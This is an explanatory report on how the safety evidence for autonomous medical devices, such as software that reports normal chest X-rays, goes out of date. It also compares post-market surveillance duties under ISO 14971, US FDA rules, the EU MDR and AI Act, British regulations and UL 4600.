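# Keeping the safety evidence for autonomous medical devices and other safety-critical systems valid in use

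## Why safety evidence goes out of date

Safety evidence is the test results, analyses, trials and field data that a maker offers to show that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Makers of medical devices, vehicles, aircraft and industrial machines gather most of it before they sell anything, and a regulator or independent assessor usually judges it at that point. The system then stays in use for years, while hospitals replace the equipment around it, the maker updates its software, and users find new uses for it. After enough of these changes, the evidence may describe a system, a place or a way of working that no longer exists.

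Safety evidence has continuous validity if it still describes the system as it is now, where it operates and how people use it. Regulators and standards bodies increasingly ask for this. Continuous validity is hardest to show for autonomous systems, which make decisions or act without a person approving each one.

### Claims, assumptions and safety cases

A claim is a statement that someone has to show to be true. Rasmus Adler and Michael Kläs, safety researchers at a German Fraunhofer institute, used the example of an ordinary electrical appliance in an article for KAN, the German commission that represents occupational safety in standard-setting. The claim "this appliance is safe" depends on narrower claims: the electrical hazard is under control because the power cable is undamaged, and the cable is undamaged because its insulation is adequate. The last claim needs direct evidence, such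 as an insulation test report.

An assumption is a condition that the argument takes as given, for instance that the current through a cable stays below a certain level. If someone later runs a higher current through the cable, the test report is still an accurate record of what happened in the laboratory, but the conclusion no longer follows from it. Most expired safety evidence has gone out of date in this way.

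A safety case sets out the whole chain in writing. *Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)* (Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues, 2026) uses the common definition of a safety case as a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a given application in a given operating environment. The appliance's safety case would argue from the insulation test to the claim that the appliance is safe, and would include the limit on the current as a step in that argument.

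A hazard is a potential source of harm, such as a live wire. Risk combines the probability of harm with its severity, so a live wire behind a locked panel is the same hazard at a lower risk. A guide from ISO/IEC (2019) gives harmonised definitions of such terms for people who write medical-device standards. Software rarely shocks or burns anyone, so *Characterization Considerations for Medical Device Software and Software-Specific Risk* (2025), from IMDRF, the forum where national device regulators coordinate, emphasises hazards in information, meaning a wrong, late or missing diagnosis.

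Verification means checking that a system meets its written requirements, for example that an electrical appliance's insulation withstands the specified voltage. Validation means checking that a system that meets those requirements also does its job for real users in real conditions, for example that people can use the appliance in a wet kitchen without getting a shock. Machine-learning engineers often use "validation" to mean tuning a model during training. The FDA, the US device regulator, avoids that usage in its glossary because the word has a regulatory meaning.

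### Software that reports normal chest X-rays

Some software now issues "normal" chest X-ray reports without a radiologist reading the image. If the software finds no sign of abnormality, it writes a normal report, which goes to the doctor who requested the X-ray. All other images go to a radiologist.

Oxipit, a company founded in Lithuania, announced that its product ChestLink was the first medical imaging application approved by regulators to make a diagnosis autonomously. ChestLink received a CE mark, which allows sale in the EU, as a device in Class IIb, the second-highest risk class. The imaging company Sectra, which completed its purchase of Oxipit in April 2026, dates the launch to 2022 on its page *Oxipit*. Constantin (2026), in *Vara wins world's first CE mark for autonomous breast AI*, reported that a Berlin company had since obtained the same class of certificate for software that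 clears mammograms in organised screening.

The attraction is plain enough. Nash, Vaz and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous reporting of 'normal' chest X-rays by artificial intelligence*, put the UK's shortage of radiologists at 30% and the number of X-rays waiting more than 30 days for a report at about 330,000. (UK rules still require a human to sign each report, so hospitals there cannot yet use such software autonomously.) They propose that the software should do no worse than the professional standard for human reporting. That suggests a central claim for its safety case:

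> When the software reports a patient's chest X-ray as normal and no radiologist reads it, the patient faces no greater risk from a missed finding than if a competent radiologist had reported it.

The claim holds only on certain assumptions, and a maker would have to write down at least these:

- **Scanner.** The images come from the types of X-ray machine on which the maker tested the software.
- **Patients.** Their ages, illnesses and backgrounds resemble those of the patients in the tests.
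- **Prevalence.** Abnormalities are about as common as they were in the tests.
- **Version.** The hospital runs the version that the maker tested, with the same threshold for calling an image normal.
- **Use.** Referring doctors read "normal" as a statement about the image, and go on investigating when the patient's symptoms call for it.

A change in prevalence, or how common a condition is among the patients examined, can make a device's results less reliable even if its software stays the same. *Autonomous chest x-ray image classification, capabilities and prospects* (Vasilev, Bazhin and colleagues, 2026) pooled 11 studies of such software and found a sensitivity of 97.8% (the share of abnormal images that the software flags) and a specificity of 94.8% (the share of normal images that it passes as normal). The paper also gives a range of 1% to 20% for the prevalence of abnormalities in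 chest X-rays. At 1%, 100 of every 10,000 X-rays are abnormal, the software misses about 2 of them, and roughly one "normal" report in 4,300 is wrong. At 20%, 2,000 are abnormal, the same software misses 44, and about one "normal" report in 170 is wrong.

Sensitivity also varies between populations. When Vasilev and colleagues split the studies in their review by population, estimated sensitivity was 99.9% for the general population and 96.2% for hospital patients. At those rates, the software would miss 1 in every 1,000 abnormal images in the first group and 38 in the second. The 99.9% estimate is somewhat doubtful, because the three general-population studies had sensitivities of 66.7%, 97.2% and 99.9%. Even so, a manufacturer that tested its software on healthy people at a screening centre could not assume the same sensitivity on a chest ward.

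### Four ways evidence expires

**The surroundings change.** A hospital buys a new X-ray detector, or its patients get older as the town ages. *Identifying and understanding significant change due to drift when assessing AI models* (Rotalinti, Ordish and colleagues, 2026), a consensus paper from an expert group hosted by the UK regulator, cites a breast-screening system whose recall rate tripled after a software update to the mammography machine. The AI itself had not changed. A jump in recalls is easy to notice. If a new detector instead made the chest X-ray software pass abnormal images as normal, the radiologists' worklists would get shorter, and staff might mistake the fault for an improvement.

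Such changes are called drift, and different kinds of drift need different responses. Here, *X* is the input (the image) and *y* is the correct answer (normal or abnormal).

Input drift, which statisticians call covariate drift, is a change in *P(X)*, the distribution of images that arrive. The new detector causes this kind of drift. Concept drift is a change in *P(y | X)*, the relation between an image and its correct answer. It would occur if a professional body decided that lung nodules below the old size limit now need follow-up, because the correct answer for the same image could change from "normal" to "abnormal". Rotalinti and colleagues add target drift, a change in *P(y)*, which covers the shift in prevalence discussed above.

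A hospital can detect input drift without knowing any diagnoses, by comparing this month's images with the test images. Concept drift may leave no trace in the images, so detecting it requires correct diagnoses for recent cases, from a radiologist, a CT scan or the patient's later history. Rotalinti and colleagues warn that a fall in accuracy doesn't identify the cause, because all three kinds of drift can produce one. Some input drift does little damage to a model's ability to rank patients by risk but still moves many of them across the threshold for treatment.

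**The system changes.** The maker releases a new version or changes the threshold. Nash and colleagues cite studies in which software tuned for autonomous use reached sensitivities above 99% but cleared only 28% to 67% of the normal images. A hospital that hopes to save more work has reason to ask for a looser threshold, but test results from the strict threshold do not cover the looser one. Makers can avoid this problem with a locked model, which by the FDA's definition always gives the same output for the same input and does not change with use. The detector, the patients and the doctors can still change when the model is locked.

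**People use the device differently.** Nash and colleagues describe a lifelong smoker with a cough and weight loss, who may need a CT scan even though the chest X-ray is normal. Doctors might know this well when X-ray-reading software arrives, but after two years of fast and reliable normal reports, some might stop ordering the scan. Patients would then be worse off even though the software's accuracy had not changed. A hospital could also begin to send the software X-rays taken after surgery, where the task is to tell expected changes from urgent ones. IMDRF treats two otherwise identical products with different intended contexts of use as distinct devices, so on its view a hospital that changes the use is in effect running a different, untested device.

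Safety evidence may not closely match how a system is used, even on the first day. Constantin notes that the headline study of Vara, the mammogram company, tested a different mode from the autonomous one covered by the company's certificate.

**New knowledge can show that the original reasoning was wrong.** Hawkins and Ryan Conmy (2023), in *Identifying Run-time Monitoring Requirements for Autonomous Systems*, point out that some of the predictions and assumptions in a safety case may turn out to have been incorrect all along. Test labels are a likely source of such errors. Developers sometimes label X-rays with a program that extracts diagnoses from old written reports, and Rotalinti and colleagues single out "No Finding" as a label that such programs apply inconsistently. If a maker discovers years later that some of its "normal" test images showed disease, its published sensitivity was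 already wrong on the day of approval. The word "normal" also has no standard definition. One study described by Nash and colleagues excluded every chronic change and anatomical variant from "normal" and put minor findings in a separate class, "unremarkable". If the maker and the hospital turn out to have meant different things by "normal", the safety argument was never valid. A monitor that looks for change will not detect these errors, because they were present from the start.

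### When no clinician checks the output

IMDRF describes autonomy as a spectrum and names four points on it. Applied to chest X-rays they look like this:

| Degree of autonomy | What the software does | What the radiologist does |
|---|---|---|
| Non-autonomous | Marks a suspicious area | Reads every image and writes every report |
| Supervised | Issues reports without waiting for approval | Watches, and can step in or stop it |
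| Conditionally autonomous | Reports normal images alone, passes on the rest | Reads only what the software passes on |
| Autonomous | Reports every image | Nothing |

IMDRF's example of conditional autonomy is software that filters out normal findings and sends abnormal ones to a clinician. The FDA glossary uses nearly the same product as its example of autonomous AI. The difference is mainly whether the label describes the whole day's worklist, where the software acts alone on only some of the images, or a single patient's image, which no clinician sees if the software clears it.

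A radiologist who reads an image alongside the software can stop a wrong report from going out when the two disagree, and the disagreement is recorded. Enough of these records show when the software is getting worse, and often where. Without the radiologist, both the check and the record are lost. Nash and colleagues observe that discrepancy audits, the usual quality check in radiology, are no longer available once radiologists leave the process. They expect little from adverse-event reports, because people rarely report problems with medical devices. A missed tumour may come to light only when the patient falls ill months later, perhaps at another hospital, where no one has reason to check the old X-ray.

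Their suggested substitute is for radiologists to re-read a random selection of the images that the software called normal. This recovers some of the data. It does not recover the safeguard, since a patient outside the sample still has no second reader. It may also have a weakness of its own. Nash and colleagues worry that radiologists who see few normal images will slowly shift their own sense of what normal looks like, in which case the yardstick for the audit would drift too. (Mixing some normal images back into their work might prevent that.)

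An autonomous system could still be safer on average than a radiologist from the start, and stay so. Radiologists miss things, and Vasilev and colleagues suggest that long runs of normal images make them miss more. But the hospital has lost its routine way of finding out whether the system is safe, and somebody has to build another. Vara seems to agree. According to Constantin, the company credits its certificate more to the safety layer around the model than to the model itself.

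### Three demands that are easy to confuse

"Monitor the device after sale" can mean at least three things, and a maker can satisfy one of them while failing another.

Reporting harm means telling the maker or the authorities when a patient has been hurt or nearly hurt. It works only after something has gone wrong, and only if somebody connects the event with the device.

Measuring performance means tracking figures such as sensitivity while a device is in use, whether or not anyone has been harmed. The FDA has asked for ideas on how to do this, including how to detect changes in a device's inputs and outputs, according to *FDA seeks input on evaluating AI-enabled medical devices* from RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists.

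Showing that the whole argument still holds means going back to the safety case and checking each claim and assumption against what is now known. The example of the doctors who stopped ordering CT scans for smokers shows why this should be kept separate from the other two. Sensitivity has not changed, and no one has filed an incident report because the X-ray reports were correct. Only a check on the assumption about use would reveal the problem. Conversely, a single missed tumour is a harm worth reporting, but it may fall well within the error rate explicitly accepted in the safety case.

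Hawkins and Ryan Conmy list nine kinds of operating evidence that could undermine the safety case for the part of a self-driving car that detects objects. One is a performance measure, the number of pedestrians missed per 1,000 miles, and another is incident reports. The other seven include camera images unlike those in the tests, a camera that has gone more than six months without calibration and a software version that nobody approved. Guidance does not always cover evidence from operation. The top claim in the SACE guidance is that a system is sufficiently safe throughout its operational life, but the activities it describes end when the system enters service.

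People who agree that safety evidence goes out of date still disagree about what to do. Some would keep the device fixed and test it thoroughly before sale for a well-defined use, so that little of the evidence can go out of date. Others would have the maker and the regulator agree in advance on the changes the maker may make, and then measure performance in use. Advocates of the dynamic safety case would keep checking the safety argument's assumptions against operating data and revise them when they fail. Engineers who favour runtime assurance would add a simpler, trusted component to override the complex one whenever it comes near a safety limit.

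## What medical-device rules require after a device is on sale

Medical-device law in the United States, the European Union and Britain requires makers to keep learning about a product after they have sold it, but leaves most of the method to them, including the choice among these four approaches. How binding a text is depends on its type. Makers must obey statutes and regulations. A standard is a specification agreed among experts, and makers have to follow it only if a law adopts it, though many do so anyway because it is the easiest way to satisfy an inspector. Guidance explains how a regulator reads the law, and makers may find another way to comply. Draft guidance is only a proposal, and the FDA's most specific text on monitoring AI devices, published in January 2025, is still a draft.

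### ISO 14971 and the risk file

ISO 14971, last revised in 2019, is the international standard for managing the risks of medical devices. Its central record is the risk management file, which lists for each hazard the estimated likelihood and severity of harm, the maker's measures against it, and the reasons for accepting the remaining risk. In the file for the chest X-ray software, one entry would cover images that show a tumour but that the software passes as normal. The maker would estimate how often this happens from the measured sensitivity and the expected prevalence, list the strict threshold as a control measure, and argue that faster reports justify the remaining risk.

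Sensitivity and prevalence can both change after sale, and clause 10 of the standard deals with this. The maker must run a system that actively collects information from the production line, from users, from the people who install and maintain the device, from the supply chain and from public sources. It must then review the information for relevance to safety, looking especially for four things. The examples here are for the chest X-ray software:

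- A hazard that nobody had recognised. A hospital turns out to have been sending the software X-rays taken after surgery.
- A risk that is no longer acceptable. Radiologists re-read a sample and find twice as many missed nodules as the file assumed.
- An overall remaining risk that the benefits no longer justify. The hospital has hired more radiologists, so the software now saves patients very little waiting.
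- A change in the generally acknowledged state of the art. Competing software misses half as many tumours while clearing just as many images.

If the information bears on safety, the maker reviews the file and decides whether to reassess a known risk or assess a new one. If a remaining risk has become unacceptable, the maker must consider whether to change the device and what to do about those already in hospitals. The maker must also consider what the information implies about its own risk management process, since an unforeseen hazard may mean that the original analysis was poor. This is the closest the standard comes to addressing evidence that was wrong from the start.

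New information therefore triggers a new assessment. ISO 14971 sets no timetable, sample size or performance figure. This works fairly well for a conventional device, because a surgeon whose stapler jams will complain. Missed findings on X-rays seldom lead to complaints, so the maker of X-ray software could follow ISO 14971 in good faith for two years and receive none, whether the software was working well or badly. The word "actively" in clause 10 gives an auditor grounds to object to a maker that merely waits for complaints, but the clause doesn't specify how many of the images the software cleared should have been re-read.

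The standard's legal status differs between the EU and the US. The EU has harmonised it, so a maker that follows it is presumed to meet the corresponding legal requirements. The FDA recognises it, so makers can cite it in their applications, but US regulations do not adopt it.

### Binding rules in the United States

A quality system is the set of procedures by which a company designs, builds, checks and corrects its products. The amended quality-system rule for US makers, Part 820 of the federal device regulations, took effect on 2 February 2026. According to FDA's *Medical Devices; Quality System Regulation Amendments* (2024), its main purpose is to align more closely with the international standard that other regulators use. In a notice to colleagues abroad, FDA (2024) said the rule also emphasises risk management and risk-based decisions.

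The current US rule, the eCFR's *Quality Management System Regulation* (2024), adopts the 2016 edition of ISO 13485, a standard for quality systems, and the vocabulary clause of ISO 9000. Clause 8.2.1 of ISO 13485 requires a maker to gather post-production data and treat them as possible input to risk management. Clause 7.3.9 requires it to consider how a design change affects risk management and products already delivered. ISO 13485 refers to ISO 14971 only in notes, as further reading. A US maker is therefore legally required to feed experience from use back into risk management but has some freedom over how to do it.

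The design requirements apply to every Class II and Class III device, and to any Class I device automated with software, so they would cover every version of the X-ray software. If a maker breaks the rule, its device is "adulterated" under the underlying statute, and the FDA can act against the device and the people responsible.

The rule's most detailed requirements cover complaints, and they apply only once someone complains. If a complaint involves a possible failure to meet specifications, the maker must keep records of how it reviewed, evaluated and investigated the complaint. For complaints it investigates or has to report, the record must include the device and its identifier, the date, the complainant, the nature of the complaint, any correction and any reply.

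Inspectors can now see more of what happens inside a company. FDA's *Quality Management System Regulation* (2026), a page of answers to makers' questions, confirms that investigators may read internal audits, supplier audits and reports of management reviews, which the old rule had shielded from them. This could matter a good deal for autonomous software. If managers saw a chart of falling sensitivity in March and did nothing, an inspector can find the minutes. But there will be no chart to find unless somebody at the company decided to measure sensitivity. (An ISO 13485 certificate does not spare a company the inspection, either.)

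The rule may also apply to people other than the original maker. It defines a remanufacturer as anyone who significantly changes a finished device's performance or safety specifications, or its intended use, and it treats remanufacturers as manufacturers. A reseller that loosened the software's threshold for calling an X-ray normal might well fit that definition.

Part 803 of the same regulations separately requires makers and hospitals to report harm. A maker has 30 days to report to the FDA once it learns that its device may have caused or contributed to a death or serious injury, or has malfunctioned in a way that would be likely to do so if it happened again. The limit drops to five working days when the maker has to act to prevent an unreasonable risk of substantial harm to public health. Hospitals have 10 working days to report deaths to the FDA and the maker, and serious injuries normally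 to the maker alone. They need not report malfunctions. Part 806 requires makers to report recalls and corrections they carry out to reduce a risk to health.

These duties don't fit diagnostic software well. A device malfunctions when it fails to meet its performance specifications or to perform as intended. If the maker's published sensitivity allows for some misses, a single missed tumour is arguably not a malfunction. The maker must still report the miss once it learns that the miss may have contributed to serious harm. But no single report can show that the miss rate has risen from 2% to 4%.

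The FDA has one binding power that directly concerns performance. Under section 522 of the device statute, it can order the maker of certain Class II and III devices to carry out a surveillance study, for instance where a failure would be reasonably likely to have serious health consequences. The FDA must decide on these orders case by case, so they do not replace a general duty to measure performance.

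### The FDA's draft guidance on AI-enabled devices

The FDA's draft guidance *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025) would fill part of this gap. It describes what makers should put in their applications, and section XI covers monitoring performance after sale. The FDA uses "should" in such documents for recommendations, not requirements.

The FDA reasons that these devices can be particularly sensitive to changes in their inputs because their models depend heavily on training data. Patients, patterns of disease and data all change over time. Users may fail to notice the resulting errors, and this is more likely when a process is highly automated with little human interaction, or when different professionals follow up a prognosis later. The agency concludes that development and testing before sale may not fully control the risks.

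The chest X-ray software comes close to both situations. But the FDA words its conclusion cautiously. The conclusion is compatible with the view that good testing controls most of the risk for most devices, and the FDA says that drift does not always raise concerns about harm to patients. The agency also accepts that makers cannot fully control the places where their devices operate, but it expects them to consider how a given change affects safety and effectiveness.

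A monitoring plan, as the FDA describes it, may include:

- Methods of collecting and analysing data to detect changes in the model's performance and to assess what they mean for safety and effectiveness.
- Methods of watching for possible causes. The FDA lists changes in patient demographics or disease prevalence, shifts in input data, corrupted data (missing values, duplicate records, mismatched data types), and changes in who the users are or how they behave.
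- Software lifecycle processes with mechanisms for monitoring the device where it is deployed.
- A plan for timely updates, mitigations and corrective actions.
- Procedures for telling users about the results and about any mitigations.

The list of possible causes covers most of the assumptions behind the central claim for the X-ray software. It names prevalence and patient demographics. A new detector would show up as a shift in input data, and doctors who stop ordering CT scans for smokers would count as a change in users' behaviour. A maker that followed the draft conscientiously would therefore be checking much of its safety argument, even if it had never written the argument down. It would still have to decide how often to measure, how large a change should prompt action, and which conclusions to withdraw when an assumption fails. The list also omits mistakes in the original testing,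 such as unreliable "normal" labels.

The FDA wants the monitoring plan in the application's risk management file, where a reviewer could compare it with the risk estimates that the monitoring is supposed to check. Some responses to a fall in performance will need a new FDA application. For changes a maker can foresee, the draft points to a predetermined change control plan, which the FDA authorises along with the device.

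The draft ties monitoring to the sections of Part 820 on design validation, design changes, nonconforming products and corrective action. The 2026 amendment removed the text of those sections, but the duties remain in the corresponding clauses of ISO 13485.

The FDA has been slow to finish this guidance. MedTech Dive reported that the agency put it on its B-list for fiscal 2026, to be finalised if resources allowed. According to *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026), it is among the top priorities for fiscal 2027, which began on 1 October 2026, along with a first draft of guidance on generative AI. The agency was taking comments on its priorities until 30 November. The priority list is a goal and does not commit the agency to a date. The FDA also asked about monitoring in a discussion paper on generative AI that it issued in August (FDA, 2026). One question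 is whether strong monitoring could justify accepting more uncertainty at authorisation, according to Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026).

### Three routes to the US market

Even in final form, the guidance would affect devices differently, because the FDA ties the monitoring plan to a device's route to market, which depends on its risk. Class I devices are low-risk, Class II moderate-risk and Class III high-risk. All three classes must meet general controls, such as the quality-system rule. Class II devices must usually also meet special controls, which are requirements the FDA writes for a particular type of device.

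**510(k) clearance** is the usual route for Class II devices. The maker shows that its device is substantially equivalent to a predicate, a device already legally on the market. The two must have the same intended use, and any new technology must not raise different questions of safety and effectiveness. An AI device that meets these conditions can be equivalent to one without AI. Under the draft, the FDA generally does not require a monitoring plan for a 510(k) unless one is already a special control for that type of device, though the phrase "absent certain circumstances" leaves room for exceptions. The agency also generally does not check compliance with the quality-system rule when it reviews a 510(k), but it may look at some details if it needs assurance about continuing performance.

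**De Novo classification** is for a new type of device that has no predicate but has risks that general and special controls can manage. If the FDA grants the request, it creates a new device type with its own controls, and makers of later devices can use the first one as a predicate. The draft says that a monitoring plan may be necessary to control the risks of a new type, and that the FDA may then make the plan a special control.

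Class III devices generally need **premarket approval (PMA)**. The maker has to supply evidence that gives reasonable assurance that its own device is safe and effective, and cannot rely on the device's resemblance to another product. The FDA can attach conditions to its approval, which the draft says may include a monitoring plan.

A maker may volunteer a monitoring plan on any route. If the maker relies on monitoring to help control risk, the FDA wants the plan in the application.

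Suppose a company applies to sell autonomous chest X-ray software in the United States. Software that marks suspicious areas for a radiologist would make a poor predicate, because removing the radiologist changes the intended use and raises new questions about safety. Agler (2026), a deputy office director at the FDA, warns makers in the slides *Autonomous Decision-making in Medical Devices* that adding autonomy may change a device's classification, and that a Class II device may then need a PMA. If the company instead succeeded with a De Novo request, the special controls the FDA wrote could decide whether later devices of the same type need a monitoring plan. If the controls included a plan, every competitor that later used the software as a predicate would need one too. If they did not, those competitors could submit 510(k)s, for which the draft's default is that the FDA does not require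 a plan.

### Surgical and autonomous robots

Autonomous medical devices can treat patients as well as diagnose them. Agler defines autonomous devices as those that can perform certain tasks or make decisions with limited or no human intervention, such as insulin pumps that adjust their own doses and implants that correct abnormal heart rhythms. The definition is loose, because Agler also includes imaging software that helps to identify abnormalities, which would be non-autonomous on IMDRF's scale if a radiologist read every image.

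Surgical robots that the FDA has already cleared have some autonomous functions. Agler describes one, Moon Surgical's Maestro. While the surgeon operates, its software recognises the surgeon's instruments on camera and moves the camera to keep a chosen instrument in the centre of the picture.

Agler notes that a robot may carry out an error before its user can interrupt it. Makers face this problem as robots do more. The X-ray software mostly avoids it because days or weeks may pass between a wrong report and serious harm, and a careful doctor may still order another test. A wrong cut does its damage at once, so evidence gathered after sale can protect only later patients. Agler also worries about users who defer to the machine when it is wrong and users who lose track of the patient's condition because they have less to do. The mitigations on the slides, all of which a maker could complete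 before sale, are human factors testing, bench tests, animal and clinical studies, precision and accuracy testing, and algorithm validation.

In September 2026 the FDA published draft guidance on robotically assisted surgical devices. *FDA issues draft guidance for surgical robots* (Kelly, 2026) describes a 50-page document on what the agency wants to see in applications to sell these devices, including system stability, latency, control of instrument position, cybersecurity, clinical data and training. According to *FDA Moves into Oversight for Current, Future Robotic Surgical Systems* (2026), a summary by the insurer Medmarc, the draft covers systems under the direct control or supervision of a qualified practitioner. It excludes autonomous robots and robots whose surgeon sits at a console outside the operating room, although the FDA says some of its recommendations may be relevant to both.

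Industry has so far asked for fewer fixed requirements. RAPS's *Key groups ask FDA for limits, flexibility in robotic surgery device guidance* reports that industry and patient groups want limits on the cybersecurity requirements, consistency with the FDA's other guidance, and answers on animal testing and simulation. AdvaMed, the device makers' trade association, urged the FDA in a letter of 23 November to make the robotic surgery guidance more risk-based and less prescriptive, according to Targeted News Service.

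The FDA scheduled a public workshop for 2 and 3 December 2026 on the robots that its draft leaves out. FDA's *Evaluating Benefit-Risk in Robotic Medical Devices with Autonomous or Remote Teleoperation Capabilities* (2026) invited makers, clinicians, patients and others to discuss their experience, so that the agency could better evaluate benefits and risks. Medmarc lists terminology, technical considerations, probable benefits and risks, and future policy among the topics. Since terminology is still under discussion, rules on monitoring are probably some way off. Meanwhile, Medmarc reports that ARPA-H, a federal health research agency, will provide up to $175.3 million over five years for work that includes autonomous robots to treat strokes. Until the FDA writes something more specific, makers of these robots will have the general rules described above and whatever they can borrow from the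 draft.

### The European Union

Under Article 83 of the EU's Medical Device Regulation, which has applied since May 2021, every maker must run a post-market surveillance system proportionate to the device's risk, whatever route the device took to market. The system must actively and systematically gather data on the device's quality, performance and safety throughout its lifetime. The maker must use the data to update, among other things, its assessment of benefits and risks, its risk management, its instructions for use and its clinical evaluation (the documented assessment of the clinical evidence).

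Article 84 requires a written plan, and Annex III sets out its contents. The plan must include "suitable indicators and threshold values" for continuously reassessing the benefit-risk analysis and risk management. For the chest X-ray software, a maker might use the share of cleared images that a second reader calls abnormal, and decide in advance what share would make it reopen its analysis. The Regulation does not specify the indicator or the threshold. A maker could instead choose the number of complaints per 10,000 reports, which for this kind of software would stay low even if it missed abnormalities. It would be up to the notified body, the independent organisation that certifies higher-risk devices in the EU, to object.

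Article 85 requires makers of Class I devices to write a surveillance report and update it when necessary. For higher classes, Article 86 requires a periodic safety update report, which gives conclusions on benefits and risks, the main findings of clinical follow-up, sales volume, and an estimate of how many patients the device serves and what kind. ChestLink is in Class IIb, so its maker must update the report at least once a year and make it available to its notified body, and to national authorities on request. The notified body must review each report and record its evaluation only if the device is Class III or implantable.

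Post-market clinical follow-up, under Part B of Annex XIV, is the EU duty that comes closest to testing a device again. The maker proactively collects clinical data from the device's use in patients, perhaps through a patient register or a dedicated study, to confirm that the device remains safe, performs as intended and has acceptable risks throughout its expected lifetime. The follow-up plan must also aim to identify systematic misuse or off-label use, so that the maker can verify that the stated purpose is still correct. This would cover the hospital that starts sending X-rays taken after surgery. However, a maker can omit clinical follow-up if it justifies doing so in its surveillance plan.

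Under Article 87, a maker normally has 15 days to report a serious incident, 10 days to report a death or an unanticipated serious deterioration in someone's health, and two days to report a serious threat to public health. Article 88, which has no close match in US law, also requires the maker to report a statistically significant increase in the frequency or severity of non-serious incidents or expected side-effects, if the increase could significantly affect the benefit-risk analysis. A run of small errors can therefore become reportable even if no single error is, but the maker has to know about the errors to report them.

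Certificates last at most five years, and the maker must pass a reassessment to renew them. In December 2025 the European Commission proposed changes to the Regulation that would remove this limit and make safety update reports less frequent. The changes could reduce paperwork costs for devices that have changed little. The case for them is weaker for autonomous software, because a slow decline in performance can go unnoticed for longer when reports are less frequent.

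The EU's AI Act will add a second set of requirements. It treats AI as high-risk if it is a medical device, or a safety component of one, that needs certification by a notified body. This includes Class IIb diagnostic software. Article 72 requires the provider of a high-risk system to collect and analyse data on its performance throughout its lifetime, so that the provider can evaluate its "continuous compliance" with the Act's requirements. Those requirements include an appropriate level of accuracy, consistent performance through the lifecycle, and a design that lets people oversee the system effectively. A device maker may include this monitoring in the surveillance system it already runs. Device makers will report most incidents under the Medical Device Regulation, and the Act adds only a duty to report breaches of obligations that protect fundamental rights.

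These duties do not bind device makers yet. The Act as passed in 2024 applied them to medical devices from 2 August 2027, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed a delay to as late as 2 August 2028. The December 2025 proposal on medical devices would go further by removing the devices from the group of products to which the Act's high-risk requirements apply directly.

### Great Britain

In 2024 the UK Parliament passed new surveillance regulations for England, Scotland and Wales, and they took effect on 16 June 2025. Northern Ireland follows the EU Regulation. The British regulations apply to devices with a CE mark as well as to those with the British equivalent, so a company that sells ChestLink in Britain cannot rely on its EU certificate alone.

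The British rules in force since June 2025 are similar to the EU's. Makers must run a surveillance system for as long as the device is in use, follow a written plan, report serious incidents within the same limits of 15, 10 and two days, and report trends. They must also write periodic safety update reports for higher-risk devices, at least yearly for Class IIb. Earlier British law required much less of makers in looking for problems that nobody had reported to them.

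Like the EU Regulation, the British rules let the maker choose the performance measure. Nash and colleagues propose that radiologists re-read a random sample of "normal" X-rays. A maker could include this in a British surveillance plan, but the regulations do not require it.

### How close the law comes to continuous validity

The EU texts come closest to the phrase "continuous validity", though no law discussed here uses it. The Medical Device Regulation describes risk management as a continuous iterative process over the whole lifecycle and calls for continuous reassessment of benefits and risks. The AI Act uses the term "continuous compliance". US law requires a working quality system and reasonable assurance of safety and effectiveness. The FDA is concerned that performance may degrade after sale, but so far it has mainly addressed this by making recommendations to makers.

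These phrases all concern the conclusions that the risk is acceptable, that the benefits outweigh it, and that the product complies. Continuous validity, as defined here, concerns the evidence and assumptions that support those conclusions. Reading the rules as requiring it is an interpretation, but a reasonable one for the EU, because a maker that must keep its benefit-risk assessment up to date can hardly rely on a sensitivity figure from a scanner its customers no longer own. A maker could answer that the law requires surveillance in proportion to risk, and that a year with no adverse signal is enough to confirm the old assessment. That argument is fairly good when a clinician checks each output but poor when nobody does, because the maker would then expect no signal whether or not the old assessment still held.

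The table shows what each text requires of a maker. "Renewed argument" means re-examining the reasons for thinking the device safe. No regime requires a full re-examination, in which the maker rechecks every claim and assumption in a safety case.

| Regime | Status in December 2026 | Harm reports | Performance measurement | Renewed argument |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 14971 | Voluntary standard | Left to national law | No set measure | Yes, for the risks that new information affects |
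| US quality-system and reporting rules | Binding | Yes | Only where the FDA imposes it on a device or type | In part, through feedback into risk management |
| FDA draft guidance on AI devices | Proposed | Left to existing rules | Recommended | In part, when performance or its causes change |
| EU Medical Device Regulation | Binding | Yes | Yes, with measures the maker chooses | Yes, for benefits, risks and clinical evidence |
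| EU AI Act | Passed, not yet applicable to devices | Mostly left to device law | Yes | Yes, for compliance with the Act |
| British rules of 2025 | Binding | Yes | Yes, with measures the maker chooses | In part, through periodic conclusions on benefits and risks |

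## What standards for vehicles, aircraft and industrial machines require

Medical-device law does not require a manufacturer to write out and recheck its whole safety argument. The newest rules for automated vehicles come closer to requiring this. Aviation relies less on one written argument than on duties shared among the designer, the airline and the regulator for as long as the aircraft flies. Industrial safety rules place much of the responsibility on the company that runs the machine.

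### Voluntary standards for road vehicles

UL 4600 is a safety-case standard for vehicles that drive without human supervision. Underwriters Laboratories, a US standards organisation, announced it on 1 April 2020. Mobility Engineering's *Underwriters Labs Publishes First AV Safety Standard* stresses that it concerns the quality of the safety argument and prescribes no particular technology. The third edition, of March 2023, added self-driving trucks, according to UL Standards & Engagement's *Autonomous Trucking Incorporated Into Third Edition of UL 4600* (2023). The standard lists the topics that a safety case must address, but UL notes that it sets no pass mark for safety.

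Makers have to use experience on the road to update the safety argument. Edge Case Research (2020), a company whose chief technology officer led the drafting, says a maker should use its field data to check whether the system behaves safely, whether the assumptions in the safety case are true, and whether the data look as the maker expected. The maker checks these using safety performance indicators, which are measurements with thresholds tied to claims in the argument. Suppose the safety case for a driverless taxi assumes that its cars will meet a mobility scooter once every 1,000 miles. If they meet one every 100 miles, the maker has a reason to revisit the argument even if no car has hit one. Under the same approach, the maker of the chest X-ray software would track how often doctors order a CT scan for a smoker with a normal report.

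UL 4600 calls for assessors who are independent of the people who built the vehicle, though they may work for the same company. No US federal law requires a company to follow the standard. A company that lets its safety case lapse can no longer honestly claim to conform, but it can keep operating its cars unless a regulator or customer requires conformity.

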